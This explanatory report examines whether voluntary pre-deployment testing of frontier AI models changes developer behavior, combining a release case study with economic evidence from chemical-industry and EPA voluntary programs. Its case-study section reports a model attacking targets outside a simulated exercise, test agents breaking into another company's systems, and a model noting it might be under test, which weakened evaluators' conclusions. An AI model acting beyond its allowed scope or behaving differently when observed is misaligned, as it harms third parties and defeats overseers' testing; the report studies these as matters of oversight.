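# Do Voluntary Pre-Deployment Testing Frameworks Change Developer Behavior?

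## What are these frameworks, and what would count as changing behavior?

A voluntary pre-deployment testing framework is a set of practices under which an AI developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, or lets outsiders test it, with no legal penalty for declining. The frameworks apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. Britain and the United States have relied on such arrangements since 2023, and other industries, including chemicals, have used similar ones for longer. People disagree about whether these frameworks work, partly because they confuse three different things: signing a promise, keeping it, and doing something the company would not have done anyway.

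### One model, from training to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of what happened before that date. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.)

The process starts with a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's policy has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. A model at that level needs extra safeguards even inside the company, so OpenAI began work well before any customer could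 use Astra. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored the model's actions, and didn't allow wide use by staff until the model had passed tests of whether it stays within its instructions.

The tests covered three dangers: help with hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, which here means a model acting against its instructions in ways that people fail to notice or stop.

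To test Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised only for safety and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some production defenses. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Irregular, an AI security lab, ran a separate set of 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results of OpenAI's own test were more alarming than Irregular's, and OpenAI relied on them in rating the model Critical.

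One set of biological tests measures whether a model could help a novice make a known threat, and the other measures whether it could help an expert design a new one. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold on three of the four novice tests, where OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underrating the model, and on none of the four expert tests. OpenAI therefore treated it as High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested pre-release copies, including one without the usual training to refuse. It found that the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

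Two outside groups tested Astra for loss of control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It did so in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days for its tests. It saw little misbehavior, but Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be under test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

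Three days of testing access is short, but not extremely so. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list is tentative. The periods range from three working days, for UK AISI with one Anthropic model, to about three weeks, for the evaluation group METR with GPT-5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as dependent on the developer's discretion and only rarely starting more than a few weeks before launch. This can make tests less rigorous and reduce confidence in the results, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*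 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outsiders never see the developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are good enough.

On release day, OpenAI published the system card and a short summary of it, *Safety overview* (2026). The card's account of safeguards summarizes an internal report, but OpenAI omitted details from the card that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group received the internal report and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

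Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also takes input from outside testers but makes the launch decision itself. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic did most of the testing in-house and used outside testers' input in the launch decision. Under the Anthropic policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make that decision and share it with the board before going ahead.

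### Four kinds of voluntary arrangement

The promises behind this testing take several legal and practical forms, and it matters which one a piece of evidence concerns.

A *management standard* describes good practice for a process, and an organization adopts as much of it as it likes, usually without signing anything. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is an example. An *industry code* comes from a trade association, which can make it a condition of membership, as American chemical makers did with Responsible Care. A *public pledge to government* is a list of promises from named companies, such as the AI commitments the White House announced in 2023.

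An *access agreement* is a narrower arrangement in which a developer lets a government tester examine its models. In the United States the tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, founded as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These provide for tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier agreements, which CAISI has since renegotiated, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. In all, five companies have agreements.

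A company's own safety framework is hard to classify among these. Its content resembles a management standard, but because the company writes it for itself and publishes it, it also works as a pledge to nobody in particular.

The forms differ in what an outsider can check. Nobody keeps a full list of the organizations that use a management standard, so even counting them takes a survey. A pledge lists its signatories, but its promises may be so general that no one can tell whether a company has kept them. An access agreement is at least specific, since it requires the developer to hand over a given model by a given day.

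Six dates are enough to place the main examples:

- **1988:** The US chemical industry's trade association adopts Responsible Care.
- **February 2014:** NIST publishes the first version of its Cybersecurity Framework.
- **July 2023:** The White House announces the first voluntary commitments by AI companies.
- **November 2023:** The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, starts building its testing team.
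- **August 2024:** The US government announces its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs an order that encourages developers to give the government early access to models but, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses, does not require it.

### Uptake, compliance and effect

*Uptake* is how many of the relevant organizations sign a framework or say they use it. *Compliance* is how fully the signatories follow it. *Effect* is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the framework.

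A framework can have high uptake but low compliance, as it would if every frontier developer promised a government tester 20 working days with each new model and then allowed three. Real cases are harder to judge, because measuring compliance requires knowing exactly what a company promised. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Whether that was a breach depends on whether Anthropic had promised to submit every model. If it had not, the refusal shows only how much discretion the arrangement allowed. Compliance is even harder to judge when a framework is unpublished, because outsiders cannot check conduct against a document they have not seen. The White House finalized its own voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released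 it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A compliance score is a poor measure of a pledge's effect. The simplest way for a company to keep a pledge is to promise what it already does. If a developer has run biological tests on every model for two years and then pledges to run them, it will have a perfect record, but the pledge will not have changed its behavior. A company could also break a pledge and still change its behavior a good deal, for example by promising testers 20 days of access to a model and giving them ten, when it used to give none.

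Some programs also have goals that are hard to measure. Borck, Coglianese and Nash (2011) include better relations between business and government among the goals of programs for environmentally advanced firms, and treat measuring such goals as a problem in its own right. An access agreement might have similar value without changing any release, for example by teaching government staff how frontier models behave.

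### The selection effect

The obvious way to look for an effect is to compare companies that signed with companies that did not. Take an invented program whose signatories test 80% of their releases for dangerous abilities, while other developers test 40%. The gap of 40 points looks like a triumph. But now add the figures from before the program began:

| | Before the program | During the program | Change |
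|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Other developers | 35% | 40% | +5 points |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |

The signatories were already more careful than the other developers before the program began. Both groups then improved by five points, perhaps because customers everywhere had started to ask about safety. The estimate of the program's effect is the difference between the two changes, which economists call a difference in differences: (80 − 75) − (40 − 35) = 0. The 40-point gap between the groups is a selection effect, a difference that existed before the program and can be mistaken for its result.

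Selection can also hide a program's success. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from a program's reputation. If such companies joined and went from testing 20% of their releases to 50%, while other companies stayed at 60%, the signatories would still test a smaller share than the others, even though the same calculation gives an effect of 30 percentage points.

The method's weak point is its assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. It also assumes that the program did not affect non-signatories. If the program raised expectations across the industry and non-signatories began testing to keep up, then the program caused part of their five-point rise, and the estimate of zero is too low.

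Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih studied two American climate programs, Climate Wise and the Energy Department's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, because a firm's decision to join may be correlated with its results. They used confidential census data to build a comparison group of manufacturers. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* estimates that the effect on participants' fuel and electricity spending was no more than 10% and probably under 5%, and finds virtually no evidence of a statistically significant effect on fuel costs.

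### What would show an effect in AI

A testing program has an effect if it leads a developer to run a test it would have skipped, fix a flaw it would have missed, or delay or restrict a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. A finding alone is not enough. OpenAI included UK AISI's results on out-of-scope attacks in the Astra card and released the model, but those results are evidence of an effect only if they changed the model, its safeguards or its release.

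Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while the company strengthened its safeguards, and initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It tied the stronger safeguards to the Critical rating, so the natural reading is that the safety framework worked as intended.

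An earlier incident could also explain the slowdown. AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward to secure its own infrastructure, and kept certain larger training runs on hold for longer. It also built one of its new tests in response to the incident. OpenAI would probably have slowed down even without a framework, and it does not say how many of the lost weeks were due to each cause.

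The law also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a test is voluntary. Anthropic engages outside testers under a compliance framework that serves California's frontier AI statute and the EU code of practice as well, so a test that looks voluntary may be meant to satisfy a regulator.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) could study a voluntary program for cutting toxic emissions because American plants had to report those emissions to the government whether or not they joined. They avoided relying on voluntary reports, citing earlier work that found a strategic bias in what firms chose to disclose about greenhouse gases. AI has no comparable record of tests run and flaws found that covers both signatories and non-signatories, before and after signing. Only five companies have US access agreements, so one security incident or change of leadership can shift the group's average. Developers outside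 the group mostly build less capable models, so they make a poor comparison, and the leading developers all face much the same laws, customers and press. Comparing a company with its own past is also unreliable, because each new model is more capable than the last and might call for more testing with or without an agreement.

The most convincing individual cases would have dated documents showing what the developer planned to release, what an outside tester then found, and what the developer changed because of it. They would also come from a time when no incident or law gave the developer another reason to make the change.

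## Why would a developer keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

Full testing takes money and time, and under a voluntary framework no court will punish a developer that skips it. Economists and political scientists have studied the same puzzle in older industries, mostly in programs to reduce pollution. They give four main reasons a company might keep its promise: the reputation it shares with other members of a program, fear of a new law, the damage that one company's accident does to its competitors, and professional norms. These reasons lead to different predictions. A company that tests to avoid a law should test less once that law is no longer a threat, while a company whose engineers regard testing as part of the job should keep testing.

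### Reputation

Customers can't see how carefully a developer tested a model, and they have little reason to trust its own assurances. A program can help by lending its name to companies that meet a standard. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) compare such programs to clubs. In exchange for meeting the standard, members can use the program's name with customers, investors and regulators. Economists call the name a *club good* because the program can stop outsiders from using it, but one member's use doesn't leave less of it for the others.

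A member benefits from the program's good name whether or not it meets the standard. If many members free ride in this way, people stop trusting the program and the name becomes worthless to honest members too. Club theory therefore predicts compliance only where a program can catch and punish shirkers. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions as tools for doing this.

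Weak checking also affects who joins. A program that admits everyone and checks no one may fill up with careless companies that want a good reputation, a problem known as *adverse selection*. A very strict program may attract only companies that already met the standard, and so change little. A large membership makes a program better known, but if every company belongs, membership doesn't help anyone pick out the careful ones. For example, knowing that a developer signed a CAISI agreement doesn't help a customer choose among the five that did.

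Competitors can also share a reputation without any program. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* builds on their earlier work with Michael Lenox on the idea that this happens when outsiders can't tell an industry's companies apart. An accident at one company may then bring boycotts or regulation on all of them. Barnett and King looked at the stock prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They left out the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, but compared accidents before and after it. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the stock prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss was about 1.1%, and once the industry had set up Responsible Care it was negligible.

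If companies share a reputation, they should be most willing to cooperate after a disaster, when each has the most to fear from the others' mistakes. But they should also be tempted to free ride, because an industry's good reputation protects every company in it. Barnett and King found that members of Responsible Care were no better protected from other firms' accidents than non-members. This is evidence against club theory, in which only members get the benefit.

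It is also unclear whether better safety produced the protection. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King suggest that the program worked partly by keeping the public informed before and after accidents. A shared reputation can motivate developers to improve their publicity as easily as their testing.

Outsiders may also judge an industry by its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the experience of European chlorine producers, argues that this is increasingly common. When they do, a careful company gains little from being even more careful, and might do better to help the laggard improve. Baniak and Grajzl model the more general case, in which one firm's precautions reduce every other firm's expected reputational losses. The firm that pays for the precautions doesn't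 collect those savings, so it has too little reason to take them.

### Regulation and norms

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett developed the theory of *preemption*, in which companies act voluntarily to prevent a law. Lyon explains in *Regulation* (2003) that an industry that deals with the most urgent part of a problem can persuade politicians and the public that the rest isn't worth a legislative fight. The industry saves the cost of that fight and stays free to choose its own methods. The three economists think the public is unlikely to be worse off, because activists can still push for a law if the voluntary effort proves too weak.

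If preemption is the main motive, we would expect companies' effort to rise and fall with the threat of regulation, and companies to do only as much as it takes to prevent a law. Preemption also has its own free-rider problem, because companies that did nothing to prevent a law still benefit from its absence.

Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* models an unenforceable agreement that a polluter makes under the threat of a legislated pollution quota. It finds that the agreement can be better for society than the law, but only if lobbying of the legislature is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. Patience matters because a company pays for compliance now, while the law it hopes to avoid would come later.

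A government's voluntary program is an ambiguous sign of how serious the threat of regulation is. Lyon points out that in the United States such programs tend to appear when there is no real threat. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, gave up on it by June, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programs instead. Companies that expect a voluntary program if a bill fails also have more reason to fight the bill. An AI developer could take a request for voluntary testing as a warning that a law will follow, or as evidence that the government couldn't pass one. Under preemption theory, it would test more in the first case than in the second.

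A company that exceeds its promises for political reasons may want regulation rather than be trying to prevent it. In 1988, after new evidence that CFCs, a family of refrigerants, were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. By June 1990 governments had tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on such chemicals, to phase out CFCs completely. DuPont gained more than anyone else because it was well ahead in developing substitutes. According to Lyon's *Regulation* article, its promise had shown regulators that a phase-out was affordable. An AI developer with a large testing team might likewise keep strict promises in the hope that a law will impose the same costs on its competitors.

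Sociologists put less weight on calculation. In their account, companies in the same field learn from one another, and their staff share professional standards and come to see certain practices as normal. Potoski and Prakash give the example of the United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility program designed as a learning network. If norms explain why companies test, testing should spread to companies that never signed anything and should continue after a regulatory threat ends. Potoski and Prakash accept that professional networks spread good practice, but they leave open whether norms alone can stop shirking.

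Some companies may break their promises because they don't know how to keep them. This is most likely at small firms. A small AI developer with nobody on staff who understands biological weapons would benefit more from technical help than from a penalty.

### When does keeping the promise pay?

A simple model shows how the rewards and penalties interact. Suppose that membership in a testing program is worth B = 50 to a developer, in millions of dollars, and that full testing costs c = 60. A developer that joins but skimps on the tests saves the 60. If someone catches it, which happens with probability q, it loses L = 200. The payoffs are:

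- **Join and comply:** B − c = 50 − 60 = −10
- **Join and skimp:** B − qL = 50 − 200q
- **Stay out:** 0

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.4, and staying out costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Join and skimp | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Best choice | Skimp | Stay out | Comply |

If checking is weak, the developer signs the framework but skimps on testing. Stricter checking stops the skimping but doesn't produce any testing, because the developer refuses to sign. It complies only if checking is strict and refusing has consequences, such as a greater risk of legislation or the loss of government contracts.

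If P is the cost of staying out, the developer complies when two conditions hold:

- qL ≥ c, so that skimping doesn't pay
- B + P ≥ c, so that honest membership is at least as good as refusal

With these numbers, a program needs both a q of at least 0.3 and a P of at least 10. If the penalty for refusing is 20 but q is still 0.1, the developer joins and skimps. Under the second condition, a reward for joining and a penalty for refusing are interchangeable. This matters because, as Potoski and Prakash note, investors and customers may punish a company for staying out without rewarding it for joining.

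Developers differ in how much extra work full testing would require. Here is what four of them would do, with everything except the cost of testing unchanged:

| Extra cost of full testing | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.4, and staying out costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 40 | Skimps | Complies | Complies |
| 60 | Skimps | Stays out | Complies |
| 90 | Skimps | Stays out | Stays out |
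| **Signatories** | **4** | **2** | **3** |
| **Developers testing in full** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Stricter checking halves the number of signatories but doubles the number of developers that test in full. Someone who judged the program by its uptake would therefore think it was failing when it had started to work. However, if skimping means running half the tests rather than none, the developers that leave may run fewer tests than before.

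*Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) compares three voluntary programs at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its findings fit the prediction that strictness reduces uptake. To join the 33/50 program on toxic emissions, a company only had to send a short letter promising some reduction, and more than 1,300 did. Performance Track required an independently assessed environmental management system, a good compliance record and a 22-page application, and it had about 550 members. Project XL offered waivers from regulations, but a company had to negotiate each one with regulators and local groups. Negotiations took 26 months on average, and only about 50 projects completed them.

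The stricter programs had fewer members, even though they offered bigger rewards, which should have attracted more. Entry requirements probably don't explain the whole difference, because the programs also had different aims and the EPA invited about 8,000 companies to join 33/50.

Companies that refuse to join a voluntary program can face informal penalties. The EPA promised no favors to companies in its 33/50 program, but Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam, in a study cited by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms. Bryden and colleagues (2012) reviewed voluntary agreements and concluded that some of the most effective ones include substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for not complying.

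The model takes the penalty of 200 as given, but a voluntary program often has no way to fine anyone. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper also titled *Green Clubs*, consider a program whose only punishment is permanent expulsion. A member that cheats then risks its future profits from membership, so expulsion deters cheating only if honest membership is profitable. The minimum profit per period, as a fraction of the cost that a cheater saves, is

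(1 − δ)(1 − q) / q

where δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. If δ is 0.9 and the program catches 10% of cheaters each period, honest members must earn a profit equal to 90% of the cost of compliance. If it catches 40%, a profit of 15% is enough. But for a company in more of a hurry, with δ at 0.5, the figure at the higher detection rate goes back up to 75%.

Publicity also matters. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, if any firm may join and customers never hear about expulsions, members keep their commitments only if monitoring is perfect.

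### What is different about AI

Because very few companies build frontier models, they are easier to watch than 1,300 chemical users. They are also less tempted to free ride, since each developer knows that its own misconduct could be enough to bring on a law. But having so few developers also makes expulsion a poor threat. If CAISI expelled one, the US government would lose its early look at that developer's models, which is why it wanted the agreement. The government would need some other penalty, such as publicizing the breach or withholding contracts.

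The small number of firms also affects how much they share a reputation. Most people could not have named the company that ran a given chemical plant, but many AI users know whether they are using ChatGPT or Claude, so customers might punish only the developer at fault. Legislators are less likely to make that distinction, because a law written after an accident would normally cover every developer of similar models.

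Much of the cost of testing comes from delay. Competitors can win customers during a delay of a few weeks, like the one OpenAI had with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that, of the model's testing cost of 60, 45 is business lost to competitors that release sooner and 15 is the cost of the tests themselves. If all developers waited equally long, none would lose that business, and each would pay only 15. A joint promise to test would therefore leave them all better off than if each tested alone, but each would still be tempted to break it, because it could gain 45 by releasing early while the others waited.

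Foreign competitors make such a promise harder to keep. An American program can persuade American developers to wait for one another, but it has little influence over a developer abroad that doesn't sell in the United States or want anything from the American government. Delay therefore still puts American companies at some disadvantage, even if they all keep their word. Foreign competition may also weaken the threat of regulation, if companies believe the government is too worried about falling behind to regulate them.

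Finally, many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are neither its developer's customers nor its shareholders. Suppose a test costs 60 and would prevent expected harm of 500, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost sales. The test is worth 50 to the developer and 500 to society, so the developer skips it. For the worst accidents the gap could be much wider, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

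### Would developers test anyway?

A developer that sells a dangerous product may lose customers, face lawsuits or damage its own systems, so it has some reason to test even without a program. In the model, c should therefore be the cost of testing minus whatever the developer saves by testing. If the savings are larger than the cost, c is negative, and the developer tests in full with or without a program. It would probably sign as well, since signing would cost it nothing, but the program would have no effect on it.

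Pollution control offers some support for the objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical to find cheap ways of reducing toxic emissions at a plant in Michigan. Emissions fell by 37%, and Dow saved $5.6 million a year. But when the group invited 65 other firms to join similar projects, none accepted. Lyon, writing in *Regulation*, takes this as a sign that saving money explains only a modest part of companies' voluntary efforts. A company might have savings to find and still not want an environmental group in its plant, so the refusals are weaker evidence than they look, but they do show that one company's success isn't always enough to persuade others to try.

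In AI, the objection is more convincing for some tests than for others. A developer has good reason to check whether its models will break out of a test environment, because its own network is the first thing they could damage. OpenAI didn't need a testing agreement to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons mainly protect people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer still has some interest in running them, since a single attack traced to its model could ruin the company, but it may think the risk is too small to justify a long delay.

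Self-interest also gives a developer more reason to run a test than to let outsiders see the result. A developer that finds a flaw privately can decide for itself whether fixing the flaw is worth delaying the release. If a government tester finds the same flaw, the developer has to make that decision knowing that the government is aware of the problem. A voluntary program is therefore most likely to change behavior when a test mainly protects people outside the company, when the result could delay a release, or when the developer would rather keep the result private.

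## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner and safer?

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, is one of the few such programs that researchers have tested by comparing plants whose owners belonged with a large group whose owners did not. Their studies cover American plants from 1987 to 2010. The main studies of pollution found no sign that the code made plants cleaner. One study found that it made them much safer, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the estimate suggests.

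### From a statement of policy to a condition of membership

The code began in Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe a survey that Dow Canada ran in the early 1980s. People who lived within six kilometers of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole industry. The Canadian producers' association had written a one-page statement of policy in 1979, which members were free to ignore. Several refused to sign because their lawyers feared a judge might use the statement as a standard of care after an accident. In 1984, after the Bhopal gas leak and a poll showing wide public distrust, the association made signing a condition of membership, hoping to forestall stricter regulation.

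The American industry had the same problem. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted Responsible Care on October 31, 1988, according to Phillips, who later directed the program. King and Lenox say members ratified it a year later.

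The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by customers. None set a limit on emissions. A member had to work toward "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it decided how large the reduction would be and how to achieve it. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year members graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the reports.

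Any company that wanted the association's lobbying and other services had to accept the code. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored it, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and the board that would have imposed any punishment consisted of executives from member companies. The association also depended on members' dues.

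At first the association couldn't have identified the laggards. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members had no deadline for carrying out the codes, and that only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. The association tightened the rules from 1996. It set a deadline of December 31, 1999, gave a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind, and in 2000 decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1994 a member could also ask for an outside review, but the reviewers only checked that the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked.

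### Did members cut their emissions faster?

Since 1987, plants that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals have had to report their toxic releases to the EPA. King and Lenox matched these reports with employment figures for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 through 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

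A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They took the weights from the EPA's rules on accidental spills. A company has to take emergency action if it spills one pound of a highly toxic substance such as arsenic, but for isopropyl alcohol the threshold is 5,000 pounds. The weight is 1 divided by the threshold. An invented plant that released 100 pounds of arsenic and 50,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore have weighted emissions of

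100 × 1 + 50,000 × (1/5,000) = 110

with the arsenic accounting for almost all of the total.

Big plants also release more than small ones, and a plant that makes cellulose fibers releases more than one that makes industrial gases. For each narrow sector and each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release. A plant's score is the difference between its actual and expected emissions, in standardized units, so a positive score means the plant is dirtier than similar plants. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

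In 1990 the members tended to be companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were larger than non-members, more focused on chemicals and better known, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students whether they recognized a company's name or brands. But members were also dirtier than their peers and operated in dirtier sectors. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) interprets this as adverse selection. In this interpretation, membership worked like insurance, because a company with a poor record could point to the code after an accident as evidence that it hadn't been negligent, and this protection gave it less reason to improve.

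The code itself probably didn't attract the polluters. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 member companies in 1988, before members had ratified the code, and 142 in 2001. Most of the early participants already belonged to the lobbying group when it adopted the code. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Dirty companies may instead have joined because they had more need for lobbying.

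King and Lenox then looked at how quickly companies improved. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of comparable non-members. The difference was small, about 6% of the standard deviation of scores across companies, but statistically significant. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. This method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the program hadn't sped up its members' progress, but not that it had slowed it.

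King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Members' increase was therefore about 9 points smaller. King and Lenox estimated this difference in differences in four ways and got between 7 and 11 points each time.

King and Lenox suggest that the program may have affected non-members too. If membership protected companies from criticism, activists and regulators may have turned their attention to non-members, which would make the program look worse in the comparison than it was. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier at the start. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

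### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox had not dealt properly with selection, which could have biased the earlier study's results in either direction. They also distrusted the plants' own reports of how much their output had changed since the year before, which that study had used. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of this year's output to last year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

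To correct for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for *instruments*, which are circumstances that made a company more likely to belong but had no direct connection with pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care requires less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. They also used three other instruments: whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed, whether it had been a member the year before, and how many other plants in the same line of business belonged to members.

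They applied this method to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Without the correction, members' plants released about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The correction shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the raw gap was therefore probably a selection effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be small, since the average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by about 6% a year.

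In a larger sample of 3,278 plants, membership appeared to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, a worse result than their earlier estimate. That is about as much as the industry would remove in four years at its average rate of progress.

The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, since a larger sample could change it so much. The instruments are open to question too. Companies that joined a lobbying group in the 1980s may have had older and dirtier technology, and a company that learns to clean up one plant can use what it learned at the next. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests found no sign of such problems, but these tests can't prove that an instrument is sound. Still, two research teams using different methods both found no reduction.

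### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Each had killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three, so the company had to report it to the federal workplace safety agency.

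Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants differed from the others in ways that affect the risk of an accident, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrument, this time the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company with a high share had to cut its pollution whether or not it joined Responsible Care, so joining added little cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that those rules had no direct effect on accidents, because the equipment that burns off or absorbs fumes is different from the guards and pressure controls that protect workers.

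They estimated how many accidents members' plants would have had each year with and without the program:

| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Without the program | With the program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The reduction in all serious accidents is large, at 69%. But the first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level.

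The first two rows also can't both be right. Of the 304 serious accidents, 212 were related to the codes or to chemical processes, so members' plants couldn't have had 6.70 accidents of that kind and only 4.31 serious accidents in total. The model estimated each row separately, and the contradiction is a sign of how imprecise the estimates are. The figure of 4.31 is also hard to accept because it implies that, without the program, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as other plants.

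A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with similar non-members' plants, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is less than a quarter of the main estimate but would still be worthwhile. The estimated savings are about $800 million a year with the main method and $180 million with the simpler one. The program probably prevented some accidents, but the number is unknown.

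### Why accidents but not emissions?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that a company pays for its own accidents. An explosion destroys equipment and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Many of the toxic releases in the EPA's data were legal, and companies gained little by cutting them. Visibility alone can't explain the difference, since the releases were public information too.

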